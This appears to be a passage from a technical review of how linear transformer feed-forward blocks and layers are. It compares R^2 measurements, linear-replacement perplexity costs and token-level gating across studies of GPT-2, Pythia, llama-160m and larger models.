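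*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) uses an $R^2$ that differs in several of these ways, so its scores are not comparable with Whipp's. The target is the change that a whole transformer layer, including attention, makes to the residual stream, so one token's vector is not the layer's full input. The printed formula has no intercept and divides by the squared size of the target without subtracting a mean. Salfati also restricts the predictions to the output directions that hold 95 percent of the variance. A perfectly linear layer could therefore score as low as 0.95, which is about the value he reports throughout GPT-2. His fits used 8,192 tokens for inputs of up to 4,096 dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, unpenalised least squares would score about 0.5 on its training tokens even for an output with no linear component, though his ridge penalty reduces this effect.

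The $R^2$ on held-out data depends on the choice of baseline. *The out-of-sample $R^2$* (2023) defines it as a comparison between a model and a baseline prediction, with values from minus infinity to 1. If the held-out text comes from a different source than the training text, its mean output may be far from the training mean. The same fit then gets a higher $R^2$ against the training mean than against the held-out mean used in step 5.

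The order of averaging also affects the result. A forum post titled *PSA* points out that interpretability researchers compute the fraction of variance unexplained in two ways. One divides the total squared error by the total squared distance from the mean, as FVU does here. The other divides token by token and then averages the ratios. Only the first equals $1-R^2$. If two tokens each have a squared error of 1, and their squared distances from the mean are 100 and 1, the first method gives $2/101\approx0.02$ and the second gives $(0.01+1)/2\approx0.5$.

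## How linear the feed-forward blocks of trained transformers are

Whipp measured the $R^2$ of every feed-forward block in GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, and found values from 0.22 to 0.996. These small language models each have twelve layers and a residual stream of width 768. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU in their feed-forward blocks, while llama-160m's are gated. For each block, he used exact least squares to fit an affine map to about 12,000 tokens of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and scored it on about 3,000 later tokens. Blocks in the table are numbered from zero.

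| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

No simple rule relates linearity to depth. GPT-2's most linear blocks are near the start, and its least linear ones are in the second half. Pythia's score drops to 0.45 at block 1, jumps to 0.96 at block 3, and mostly climbs from block 4 on. In llama-160m, three blocks score 0.90 or more and the other nine score below 0.6.

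Because $R^2$ leaves out the constant component, these scores only set upper limits on the linear and nonlinear shares. In GPT-2, the linear share of block 8 is at most 0.22, and the nonlinear share of block 2 is at most 0.004.

### Linear in one direction or in hundreds

Blocks with similar scores can have very different linear parts. The difference shows in Whipp's other two measures, the median per-output $R^2$ and the effective rank (roughly, how many output directions the linear part uses).

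| Block | $R^2$ | Median per-output $R^2$ | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Pythia, block 3 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Pythia, block 11 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 4 |
| Pythia, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |
| llama, block 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 |

In GPT-2's block 2, almost all the output variance lies along one direction, which the affine map predicts nearly perfectly, but the map explains only 16 percent of the variance of a typical output. In Pythia's block 0, the affine map explains 89 percent of a typical output's variance and uses hundreds of directions. Most blocks with a high $R^2$ resemble GPT-2's block 2. Of the eight blocks with an $R^2$ of at least 0.90, six have an effective rank of about six or less.

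A low rank does not always mean that only a few outputs are linear. Whipp groups Pythia's block 11 with the blocks whose linearity comes from outliers, but the median output of block 11 has an $R^2$ of 0.90. This can happen when the output vector varies along a few directions that involve most of the coordinates.

The average cosine between the true and fitted output vectors measures how closely their directions match and, unlike $R^2$, counts every token equally. In a separate run with more tokens, the average cosine was lower in GPT-2's block 1 (0.65) than in block 10 (0.85), even though block 1 had the higher $R^2$ (0.95 versus 0.74). The cosine also includes the constant component, which may account for some of the difference.

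A few tokens may produce much of the output variance in blocks like GPT-2's block 2. Language models often develop "massive activations", vectors far longer than those of other tokens, and *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports one at the first token of every text sample. Whipp ran his models on sequences of 128 tokens. Suppose the first token in each sequence has an output of length 100 in a fixed direction, while the outputs of the other tokens have a total variance of 1, of which an affine map explains 20 percent. If the map also reproduces the large output at the first token, the pooled $R^2$ is 0.99. Scoring first tokens separately would show whether this happens in GPT-2.

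Pythia-160m does have a dominant direction at about the right depth. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a single direction held 21 percent of the residual stream's variance after layer 1, 59 percent after layer 2 and 93 percent after layer 3. This fits the effective rank of 1 in block 3, although that layer's attention block could also contribute. In three untrained copies of the model, no direction held more than about 5 percent, so the dominant direction comes from training.

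Pythia's block 0 may score high partly for a different reason, the frequent repetition of common tokens. Pythia runs attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel and adds no position information to the token vectors, so its first feed-forward block receives the same input every time a given token occurs. An affine map of this width can match the outputs for several hundred different tokens, and a few hundred common tokens make up a large part of English text. The $R^2$ of 0.92 is correct for ordinary text, but a fit that weighted every token in the vocabulary equally might score much lower.

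### Is linearity learned or architectural?

Whipp argues that a block's linearity is learned rather than fixed by the architecture. The main evidence is that GPT-2 and Pythia have the same width, depth and activation function but different scores. Block 1 scores 0.95 in GPT-2 and 0.45 in Pythia, while block 10 scores 0.67 in GPT-2 and 0.86 in Pythia.

Whipp's description of the two depth profiles as opposite is too strong. The correlation between the GPT-2 and Pythia columns of the first table is about −0.2, which is closer to no relationship. Pythia's profile is much more like that of llama-160m, with a correlation of about 0.7, even though llama-160m has gated blocks. The three most linear blocks in both Pythia and llama-160m are 0, 3 and 11. These correlations are rough because each model has only twelve blocks, but they support Whipp's claim that the activation function does not determine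 the profile.

The broader claim about architecture is harder to support, because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in how they represent token positions, in whether attention and feed-forward blocks run in sequence or in parallel, and in their training text. Any of these differences could affect the result. A better test would be to train the same architecture several times from different random weights. If the profiles agreed, that would suggest that the architecture and the data together determine the profile, even though it emerges only during training.

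We can estimate the $R^2$ of each block in an untrained GPT-2 from the formulas for Gaussian inputs. The weights are initialised randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02, so with 768 normalised inputs, each pre-activation has a standard deviation of about $0.02\times\sqrt{768}\approx0.55$. A GELU with a Gaussian input of that spread has an $R^2$ of 0.81, and random output weights leave this almost unchanged in a wide layer. All twelve blocks should therefore start near 0.81. After training, they range from 0.22 to 0.996, so training probably makes some blocks more linear and others less.

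### The same blocks on other texts

Each model's profile changes little from one English text to another. Whipp repeated the survey on *Moby-Dick* and on Henry Dudeney's puzzle book *Amusements in Mathematics*, using 15,000 tokens from each. The table gives the correlation between the twelve block scores on each book and those on WikiText-2.

| Text | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
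| *Moby-Dick* | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| *Amusements in Mathematics* | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The scores changed by 0.03 to 0.07 on average, and the largest change in a single block was about 0.20. The survey did not include computer code or other languages, on which the blocks might behave differently.

Whipp fitted a new map for each text, so his results show that a block is about as linear on one text as on another, but not that the same matrix works for both. Two equally good fits can be very different maps, as in the earlier example of $x^2$. Testing whether the same matrix works for both texts would require fitting it on one and scoring it on the other.

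### A weak result for a larger model

Whipp also tested two blocks of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, gated blocks and a width of 2,048. The affine fits had an $R^2$ of only 0.04 to 0.07 on held-out tokens. The median $R^2$ across individual outputs was −0.02 in the earlier block and −0.21 in the later one, so the fit predicted most outputs less accurately than their mean did.

He treats this result as only a rough indication, and the sample size is another reason for caution. If he fitted these blocks to 12,000 tokens, as in the main survey, a held-out score of 0.05 corresponds to a true $R^2$ of about 0.21 under the approximate correction from the previous section. With 24,000 tokens, the corrected value would be about 0.13. With 12,000 training tokens, an output with no linear component would score −0.21, the same as the median in the later block.

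The same correction raises the lowest GPT-2 score only from 0.22 to 0.27, because fitting a map with 768 inputs takes fewer tokens. The two TinyLlama blocks are therefore probably less linear than any of the 36 blocks in the main survey, but by less than the uncorrected scores suggest. Two blocks from one model are too few to tell whether larger models are generally less linear.

### Scores near 0.99 for whole layers

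Whole transformer layers appear much more linear than their feed-forward blocks do alone. Razzhigaev and colleagues compared the residual stream before and after each layer in models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, and found linearity scores close to 0.99.

They describe the score as a generalisation of Procrustes similarity, which compares two sets of points after rotating or reflecting one set to match the other as closely as possible. Their score allows any matrix, not just rotations and reflections. If a layer triples one of two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance and leaves the other unchanged, Procrustes similarity is about 0.8, but their score is 1 because a matrix can stretch one coordinate more than the other.

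The score is effectively a pooled $R^2$ (see the section on training). Because it includes the residual stream, it is weak evidence that a layer's own computation is linear. It fell considerably when Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the stream.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the dominant direction in Pythia-160m's residual stream holds between 87 and 93 percent of the variance after each of layers 3 to 8. A map that predicted only this direction correctly could therefore score around 0.9.

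High averages can also hide large errors on rare inputs. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, Razzhigaev and colleagues found a few tokens with much larger errors than the rest. They hypothesize that strongly nonlinear responses to specific features on these tokens could have a large effect on the model's behaviour.

The residual stream at any layer is the sum of the outputs of all earlier blocks, but this does not make the network linear. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector to the stream changes the inputs of every later block, and that those blocks respond nonlinearly. The final change in the stream is therefore generally not a linear function of the added vector.

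### A rise with depth in Mistral 7B

Salfati fitted the change each layer makes to the residual stream, so the target excludes the copied input. He reports an $R^2$ of about 0.95 throughout GPT-2, but in Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, it rises steeply with depth.

| Mistral 7B layer | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 0.64 |
| 31 | 0.93 |

He interprets the rise to mean that early layers build features nonlinearly and late layers refine them almost linearly. The middle scores are weak evidence for this because, with only two tokens per input dimension, overfitting alone could produce a score of about 0.5.

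Salfati's ridge penalty reduces this overfitting, but it could also make the scores rise with depth. The vectors in the residual stream usually get longer from layer to layer, and a fixed penalty shrinks the fit more when the inputs are small. If Salfati used the same penalty throughout, it would have lowered the scores of the first layers the most. The last layer's score of 0.93 is more convincing because it is well above what overfitting would produce, and because replacing that layer with a linear map raised perplexity only slightly.

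### Linear maps across several layers

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, tested whether a single matrix could replace several layers. They used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and a 24-layer version of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They took one token from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and recorded its vector at every layer. For each pair of layers, they fitted a matrix, without an intercept, to predict the later layer's vector from the earlier layer's.

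Comparing each fitted matrix with copying the earlier vector unchanged shows how much of the similarity between layers comes from the residual stream alone. On 3,000 held-out sentences, the fitted matrices had higher $R^2$ scores than copying throughout both models. In BERT, copying failed completely between most pairs of layers. A fitted matrix should score higher because copying is itself one of the matrices least squares can choose, so the size of the improvement is more informative than its direction.

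Yom Din and colleagues tested whether the fitted vectors were useful by converting them into predictions of the next token. The most likely token predicted from early layers of GPT-2 matched the full model's choice 28 to 45 percent of the time. Up to layer 44, the match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than with copying. But a matrix can predict some of the final answers without approximating the layers it skips. Many next tokens are easy to guess from the current one, and a matrix fitted to the final vectors can learn those associations directly.

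The matrices also worked on a different kind of text. When Yom Din and colleagues fitted them on news sentences and tested them on Wikipedia, or the reverse, GPT-2's rate of matching predictions fell by 5.5 to 8 percent relative to matrices fitted on the same kind of text. For BERT, the rate changed by about 1 percent or less. Whipp's survey lacks this kind of transfer test, although the test here covers whole layers and their predictions rather than the $R^2$ of feed-forward blocks.

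Yom Din and colleagues also made separate linear approximations of attention, feed-forward blocks and layer normalisation in a 24-layer GPT-2. They replaced one type of component in every layer from a chosen point to the end. Replacing attention harmed the predictions least, even though the linear version cannot move information between tokens. They suggest that replacing the feed-forward blocks may do more damage because it gradually disrupts attention in later layers, and that later attention may often add little. The result therefore does not show that attention is more linear than the feed-forward blocks.

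### Why GPT-2 looks even in one study and uneven in another

Salfati reports scores of about 0.95 at every depth of GPT-2, while Whipp's scores for its feed-forward blocks range from 0.22 to 0.996. Both used the smallest GPT-2 and text from WikiText-2, but they fitted different functions and scored them differently. The other two studies made different choices from both.

| Study | Input | Output | Mean of the outputs removed | Scored on |
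|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whipp | Normalised input to the feed-forward block | Feed-forward output | Yes | New tokens |
| Salfati | Stream before the layer | Change made by the whole layer | No | Tokens used for fitting |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | Stream before the layer | Stream after the layer | Yes | Tokens used for fitting |
| Yom Din and colleagues | Stream at one layer | Stream at a later layer | No, for the fit | New tokens |

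Sample size explains little of the difference in GPT-2. Salfati used more than ten tokens for each of the model's 768 input dimensions, so overfitting would raise a true $R^2$ of 0.22 only to about 0.29.

Centring could matter more, because a large constant component raises Salfati's score. But to raise a score from 0.22 to 0.95 by itself, the constant component would have to make up about 94 percent of the average squared output. Attention probably contributes too, since it is part of the whole-layer output but not the feed-forward output.

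The scores could be so even because Salfati kept only the directions that hold 95 percent of the output. If one direction holds 95 percent, the fit can score about 0.95 by predicting only that direction, and differences between layers in the other directions would not show up in the scores. GPT-2's stream is similarly concentrated after block 3, where Salfati found that two of its 768 dimensions held 90 percent of the variance. He does not report the same figure for the changes made by individual layers, so this explanation is untested.

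*Deep Latents, Long Memory* avoids some of these problems. Its "explained variance" is also uncentred, but the paper states that the score is a share of squared size. The paper also excludes tokens whose squared length is more than 20 times the median. This changed the scores by less than 0.03 in four of five models, but in Qwen3-8B the excluded tokens accounted for most of the error. Applying several scoring methods to the same recorded GPT-2 vectors, with and without such tokens, would show which choices caused the disagreement.

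Whipp's scores are the relevant ones for feed-forward blocks because he fitted each block's output from its complete input. Even if Salfati's layer scores are correct for the function he fitted, they may be weak evidence of how linear the feed-forward block inside the layer is.

### Attention layers and models up to 70 billion parameters

Researchers trying to make language models faster have fitted linear maps in much larger models, but they usually report accuracy on tasks instead of $R^2$. In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) replaced attention blocks with linear maps in Mistral 7B and in versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used the same least-squares formula as this report to predict each token's attention output from that token's input vector alone.

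To decide which blocks to replace, they derived an upper bound on the fraction of variance unexplained. When the input and output have the same width $d$, it is

$$\mathrm{FVU}\le\sum_{i=1}^{d}(1-\rho_i^2).$$

The numbers $\rho_i$ are canonical correlations. The first is the highest correlation between any weighted sum of the inputs and any weighted sum of the outputs, and each later one is the highest correlation between sums that are uncorrelated with those already used. In all three models, every attention block in the second half of the network ranked better by this bound than every attention block in the first half.

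The bound is useful for ranking blocks but not for measuring how linear they are. With a width of 4,096 and $\rho_i^2=0.99$ for every $i$, the true FVU would be 0.01, but the bound would be about 41. The bound also weights every output direction equally, regardless of its variance. Erdogan and colleagues calculated the correlations after adding the residual stream to the attention output, so a block can rank well simply because its output is small compared with the stream.

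Task accuracy also does not distinguish blocks that are nearly linear from blocks that contribute little. Replacing eight of Mistral's 32 attention blocks with affine maps lowered average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 70.2 to 70.0 percent. Deleting eight attention blocks lowered it only to 69.4 percent, so those blocks contributed little to these tasks whether or not they were linear.

*ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) replaced several consecutive layers with one matrix. With a quarter of their parameters removed, Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters kept 88, 92 and 97 percent of their original accuracy. The larger models may have kept more because they have more layers and depend less on each one, rather than because their layers are more linear.

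These studies measured feed-forward $R^2$ directly in every block of three models with roughly 124 to 160 million parameters, and in two blocks of a model with 1.1 billion. They also scored the linearity of whole layers in models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The experiments with 70-billion-parameter models measured the effects of replacement, not feed-forward $R^2$.

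## What happens when a block is replaced by its linear part

$R^2$ measures how large a block's nonlinear remainder is, but not how much the later layers depend on it. Linear replacement tests that dependence by swapping the block for its affine fit and measuring the change in perplexity.

Because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss (the negative log-probability of the correct next token), a rise of 0.02 in average loss raises perplexity by about 2 percent. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Linear replacement removes the remainder $\tilde f(x)$ from the output, which changes the loss by approximately

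$$-g^T\tilde f(x)+\tfrac12\,\tilde f(x)^TH\,\tilde f(x).$$

$R^2$ depends only on the average of $\|\tilde f(x)\|^2$. Removing two remainders of equal size can change the loss by very different amounts if the loss is sensitive to one direction and not to the other.

Salfati showed that low-variance directions can matter a lot to a model's predictions by keeping only the highest-variance directions of GPT-2's residual stream in blocks 3 to 8. Keeping 256 of the 768 directions preserved about 99.9 percent of the variance, but perplexity rose from 47 to 145. Keeping eight directions preserved about 95 percent of the variance, and perplexity rose to 3,441.

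A dominant direction makes this problem worse. If one direction holds a fraction $w$ of the variance and a fit reproduces it perfectly, the FVU in the other directions combined is the overall FVU divided by $1-w$. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports an extreme case in Qwen-2.5-7B, where a reconstruction explained 99.96 percent of the variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

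Some approximation errors even lower the loss. *ScopeSAE* (2026) studies a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a model's internal vectors from a small number of learned directions. The model predicted better with the rebuilt vectors than with the originals. Adding back the part of the error parallel to the loss gradient lowered the loss by 0.111, but adding back the perpendicular part raised it by 0.33. A perpendicular change has no first-order effect on the loss, so this increase must come from the higher-order terms.

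### The cost of replacing one block

Balogh replaced feed-forward blocks one at a time in six models with 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters. He measured perplexity on Wikipedia text he had not used for the fits.

| Model | Blocks tested | Cheapest block | Most expensive block |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 8: +1.6% | 23: +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 5: +0.38% | 31: +3.7% |
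| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 5: +8.6% | 2: +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 12: +3.1% | 6: +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 6: +7.4% | 2: +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 10: +1.9% | 0: +513.2% |

The range for GPT-2 Medium leaves out block 0. Balogh calls replacing it catastrophic but gives no figure. He writes that every model has middle blocks whose replacement worsens performance by less than 4 percent, but his results for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B contradict this. He tested only a few blocks in those two models, so replacing some of the others may do less damage.

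In Pythia-2.8B, replacing block 0 raises perplexity from 17.7 to about 109, while replacing any one of blocks 7 to 15 raises it by less than 4 percent. In GPT-2 Large, replacing block 0 raises perplexity by 1.8 percent. Balogh suspects that the difference between the families comes from Pythia's parallel attention and feed-forward blocks and from how it represents token positions, but did not vary either feature separately.

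Fitting to 10,000 tokens probably exaggerates how much the wider models degrade when a block is replaced. Pythia-2.8B has 2,560 inputs per block, so by the approximate formula for held-out error, a fit to that many tokens increases the unexplained variance by about a third. For GPT-2 Medium, the increase is about 11 percent.

A small rise in perplexity can also mean that the block does little. Salfati tested this in the last layer of Mistral 7B, where the baseline perplexity was 11.32. Skipping the feed-forward block raised perplexity by 3.05 points, and replacing the block's output with its mean raised it by 4.51. Replacing the entire layer, including attention, with a linear map raised it by 1.71 points, or about 15 percent, so the linear part is useful there. The mean is the constant with the smallest squared error, yet using it raised perplexity more than skipping the block, which sets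 the output to zero. A smaller squared error therefore does not guarantee better predictions.

### High $R^2$, high cost

Whipp measured $R^2$ and how much replacing a block worsened the model's performance. The table shows some of his results, with percentages calculated from his baselines of 64.25 for GPT-2, 41.17 for llama-160m and 19.8 for TinyLlama.

| Block | $R^2$ | Rise in perplexity (points) | Rise (percent) |
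|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 | 4 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 2 |
| GPT-2, block 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 | 9 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 76 | 185 |
| llama-160m, block 1 | 0.47 | 19 | 46 |
| llama-160m, block 3 | 0.98 | 40 | 97 |
| llama-160m, block 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 | 21 |
| TinyLlama, two blocks | 0.04–0.07 | 2.9–5.1 | 15–26 |

An affine map explains 96 percent of the variance in llama-160m's block 0, but replacing the block with that map nearly triples the model's perplexity. The same replacement in GPT-2's block 0, where $R^2$ is 0.79, raises perplexity by 4 percent. Among the four llama-160m blocks in the table, replacing the two with the highest $R^2$ raises perplexity the most. The TinyLlama blocks have almost no measured linear component, yet replacing them raises perplexity far less than replacing llama-160m's block 0.

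In a separate run with more tokens, replacing GPT-2's block 1 with its linear part raised perplexity by 0.77 points. Whipp attributes this figure to block 2 in one place in his text, but lists it under block 1 in his table of perplexities.

Whipp's strongest evidence that a small remainder can matter comes from adding a few products of inputs to the linear map. In llama-160m's block 0, this raised $R^2$ by only 0.002 but cut the increase in perplexity caused by the replacement from 76 points to 43, so about a twentieth of the remainder's variance accounted for more than 40 percent of the increase. In block 3, the increase fell from 40 points to 12. He found both reductions again when he repeated the experiment on *Moby-Dick*. In blocks 4 to 11, the extra terms made almost no difference to perplexity.

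Whipp attributes the large drops in performance to the sensitivity of later layers to small early errors. Massive activations, which are very large values produced by early feed-forward blocks, may be part of the reason. They make later attention heads focus on particular tokens, so a fit that gets such a value slightly wrong could disturb attention throughout the rest of the model. Nobody has tested this explanation on llama-160m's block 0.

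The two studies disagree about block 0 of Pythia-160M. Balogh reports a rise of 16.9 percent and Whipp a rise of 52 points. These figures are consistent only if Whipp's baseline was above 300, which is implausible given that Balogh's was 45.1. The studies used different sequence lengths and fitting samples, and only Balogh used a ridge penalty, so increases from different studies are not directly comparable.

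### Choosing the linear map token by token

Balogh also trained a gate that decides, for each token, whether to use the linear map or the original block. He computed the cost of linear replacement at each token,

$$\delta=\mathcal L_{\text{linear}}-\mathcal L_{\text{full}},$$

and labelled tokens with $\delta$ at or below the median as safe to linearise. The simplest gate is a logistic regression on the block's input vector. It takes a weighted sum of the input coordinates and chooses the linear map if the sum exceeds a threshold, so a block of width $d$ needs only $d+1$ gate parameters.

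The gate predicts the labels poorly. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random safe token above a random unsafe one, is between 0.54 and 0.61 in GPT-2 Medium, compared with 0.5 for chance. Even so, it sends 25 to 56 percent of tokens through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1 percent.

This is possible because most mistakes barely change the loss. In block 12, the median $\delta$ is 0.003, so many tokens on either side of the threshold are nearly interchangeable. The 95th percentile is 0.45, so the 5 percent of tokens with the largest $\delta$ add at least 0.0225 to the average loss, about as much as replacing the block adds in total. On the other tokens, increases and decreases in loss nearly cancel.

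A gate that chose tokens at random would also do fairly well. If replacing a block for every token raises perplexity by 2.5 percent, replacing it for a random 40 percent of tokens should raise it by about 1 percent, ignoring effects that attention passes between tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of blocks 2 to 15 for every token raises perplexity by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. An increase of less than 1 percent is therefore weak evidence that the gate chooses tokens better than chance, and Balogh reports no random gate for comparison. His best result does suggest that it chooses somewhat better. In block 9, the gate sent 35 percent of tokens to the linear map and perplexity fell by 0.10 percent, whereas random choice should have raised it by 0.6 to 0.9 percent.

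He estimates that gates on 23 blocks would cut the model's arithmetic by about 21 percent. He does not report the perplexity with all the gates active at once, so the quality of the combined model is unknown.

### Can the token itself predict the cost?

Balogh tested 13 features of each token, including its frequency and part of speech, and found that they explained at most 1.3 percent of the variance in $\delta$ in the three blocks he examined. He had first thought that function words such as "the" needed the nonlinear block more than other words did.

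He then listed 221 tokens whose average $\delta$ in block 12 exceeded 0.05 over at least ten occurrences. Of the 149 that he could check on other Wikipedia articles, 31.5 percent still exceeded 0.05 and 26.8 percent had a negative average. The correlation between the old and new averages was 0.04 on those articles and −0.06 on passages of fiction.

These results rule out a fixed list of this kind, but they do not show that the token is irrelevant. A token that occurs ten times gets onto the list if the replacement raises the loss by more than 0.5 at just one occurrence and leaves it unchanged at the others, so many entries may be there by chance. Selecting only tokens with high averages also tends to weaken the correlation.

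Balogh concludes that context determines whether nonlinearity is needed, but his gates give only limited support for this. In block 12, a gate given only the token's embedding (its initial vector) had an AUC of 0.568, compared with 0.575 for one given only the contribution of context and 0.579 for one given both. In block 23, the last block, the figures were 0.567, 0.605 and 0.609. Context has a clear advantage only in that block, and none of the gates predicts well.

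In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) found a stronger pattern in the last block of the smallest GPT-2, where seven hidden units are active for most tokens. Deleting the block's output raised perplexity by 10.1 percent at tokens where all seven were active and by 43.3 percent at tokens where none were, which are mostly function words. Deletion also removes the constant and linear parts, so these increases don't measure the need for nonlinearity alone. The pattern did not reappear in GPT-2 Medium or Large.

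### Is some of the nonlinearity harmful?

Balogh argues that the nonlinear part of some blocks makes the model worse. The gated version of GPT-2 Medium beat the original at four of 23 blocks, but the largest improvement was 0.10 percent. He also picked the best of four gate designs for each block, which makes small improvements more likely to appear by chance.

His main evidence comes from replacing blocks 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium with fixed linear maps and fine-tuning the rest of the model on Wikipedia text.

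| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Four linear blocks, no fine-tuning | +17.9% |
| Four linear blocks, 2,000 steps of fine-tuning | −10.2% |
| Four linear blocks, longer fine-tuning | −13.5% |
| Original blocks, ordinary fine-tuning | −14.8% |
| Gated mixture of linear maps and original blocks | −17.3% |

Replacement alone made the model much worse, and the improvement came with fine-tuning. Even after longer training, the model with four linear blocks did slightly worse than the control, which had only ordinary fine-tuning. If the nonlinear parts were harmful, removing them should have given a better result than the control.

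The gated version beat the control, but it retains the original blocks, with an average weight of about 36 percent on them and 64 percent on the linear maps. It also has four extra matrices and 262,000 trainable gate parameters. Its lower perplexity shows that this mixture can outperform ordinary fine-tuning, but does not establish Balogh's claim that the original nonlinearity was "actively harmful". Testing a gate that only scales each block's output would show whether the linear maps are responsible for the gain.

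The benefit was also limited to Wikipedia text. On the fiction passages, perplexity rose by 38.6 percent with the fine-tuned linear version and by 19.7 percent with the gated one.

Whipp's controls show that fine-tuning can make a linear replacement look better than the original block. He replaced GPT-2's block 1 with a linear map and trained only that map for 200 steps on Wikipedia text. Perplexity ended 6.92 points below the original model's. Giving the original block the same training lowered perplexity by 20.70 points. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) uses a similar control. It removes layer normalisation from GPT-2 models, fine-tunes them, and compares them with intact models given the same fine-tuning. The models without layer normalisation perform slightly worse.

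Balogh proposes that future models should concentrate nonlinear capacity in the first and last layers. However, in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) got better results from concentrating feed-forward blocks in the middle layers. They trained models from scratch, removing the blocks from some layers and enlarging those in the others to keep the total size constant. In a 40-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters, placing the blocks in the middle 70 percent of layers improved average performance by 1.29 percent over the standard design. Placing them in the first 70 percent improved it by 0.69 percent, and placing them in the last 70 percent improved it by 0.52 percent. But the experiment removed blocks completely, and replacing them with linear maps might have worked better.

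### Replacing several blocks

Replacing several blocks together can raise perplexity by much more than expected from the individual increases. Replacing any one of blocks 4 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium raises perplexity by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. If these increases compounded independently, replacing all twelve blocks would raise it by 21 to 34 percent, but when Balogh replaced them together, it rose by 246 percent.

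One reason is that later blocks can amplify an earlier error. *Replacement Learning* (2026) bounds the total change in a network's output by a sum with one term for each replaced block. Each term multiplies the block's approximation error by a factor for how much later blocks can enlarge it. If later blocks do not enlarge the errors, the bound grows only in proportion to the number of replacements.

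The other reason is that every replacement changes the inputs of the blocks after it. Suppose a later block computes $x^2$ and its inputs are Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 1. The best line is $6x-8$, with an average squared error of 2. If an earlier replacement shifts the mean to 4, the error of that line rises to 7. Refitting on the shifted inputs gives $8x-15$ and brings the error back to 2.

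Salfati observed a similar breakdown when he replaced whole layers, including attention, one after another. Over five replacements, the $R^2$ of the linear fits fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151 points. He attributes this to errors accumulating in the residual stream and to the shift in inputs. He does not name the model used for this run or say whether he refitted each map after the earlier replacements, so it is unclear how much each cause contributed. He recommends replacing no more than one layer in this way.

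*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the input shift more clearly, although its replacements are not linear. It uses transcoders, wide layers with few active units, to imitate the four feed-forward blocks of a small language model. Transcoders trained separately raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when inserted one at a time and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were inserted together.

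They also trained transcoders together while feeding each one the inputs from the unmodified model. The loss rose by as little as 0.18 with those inputs, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when the same transcoders received inputs altered by the earlier replacements. Transcoders trained on altered inputs did badly on unaltered ones because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors. Their good performance as a group therefore did not mean that each one imitated its block faithfully.

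The order of fitting therefore matters. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) compares several schedules for replacing the layers of a network. If each replacement is fitted independently on the original network's inputs, its inputs shift when the replacements are combined. Fitting them in order, with the earlier ones frozen, lets errors propagate forward. The paper's preferred schedule retrains all the earlier replacements each time a new one is added.

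Balogh's version of gradual replacement used fixed linear maps and fine-tuned the rest of the model for 50 steps after each replacement. Perplexity equalled the original model's with five blocks replaced and was 72 percent higher with twelve. The comparison is biased toward the linear maps because the original model was not fine-tuned. With one block replaced, the fine-tuned model's perplexity was already 8.8 percent lower than the original's.

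Shopkhoev and colleagues avoid errors between successive replacements by replacing a whole run of layers with one fitted matrix. The matrix takes the original model's vectors as input. They merge it into the preceding layer, so it adds no parameters. But a single matrix must approximate the combined effect of all the layers it replaces, including their attention.

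## Using the linear part and the remainder to interpret a network

### Ten directions in an MNIST classifier

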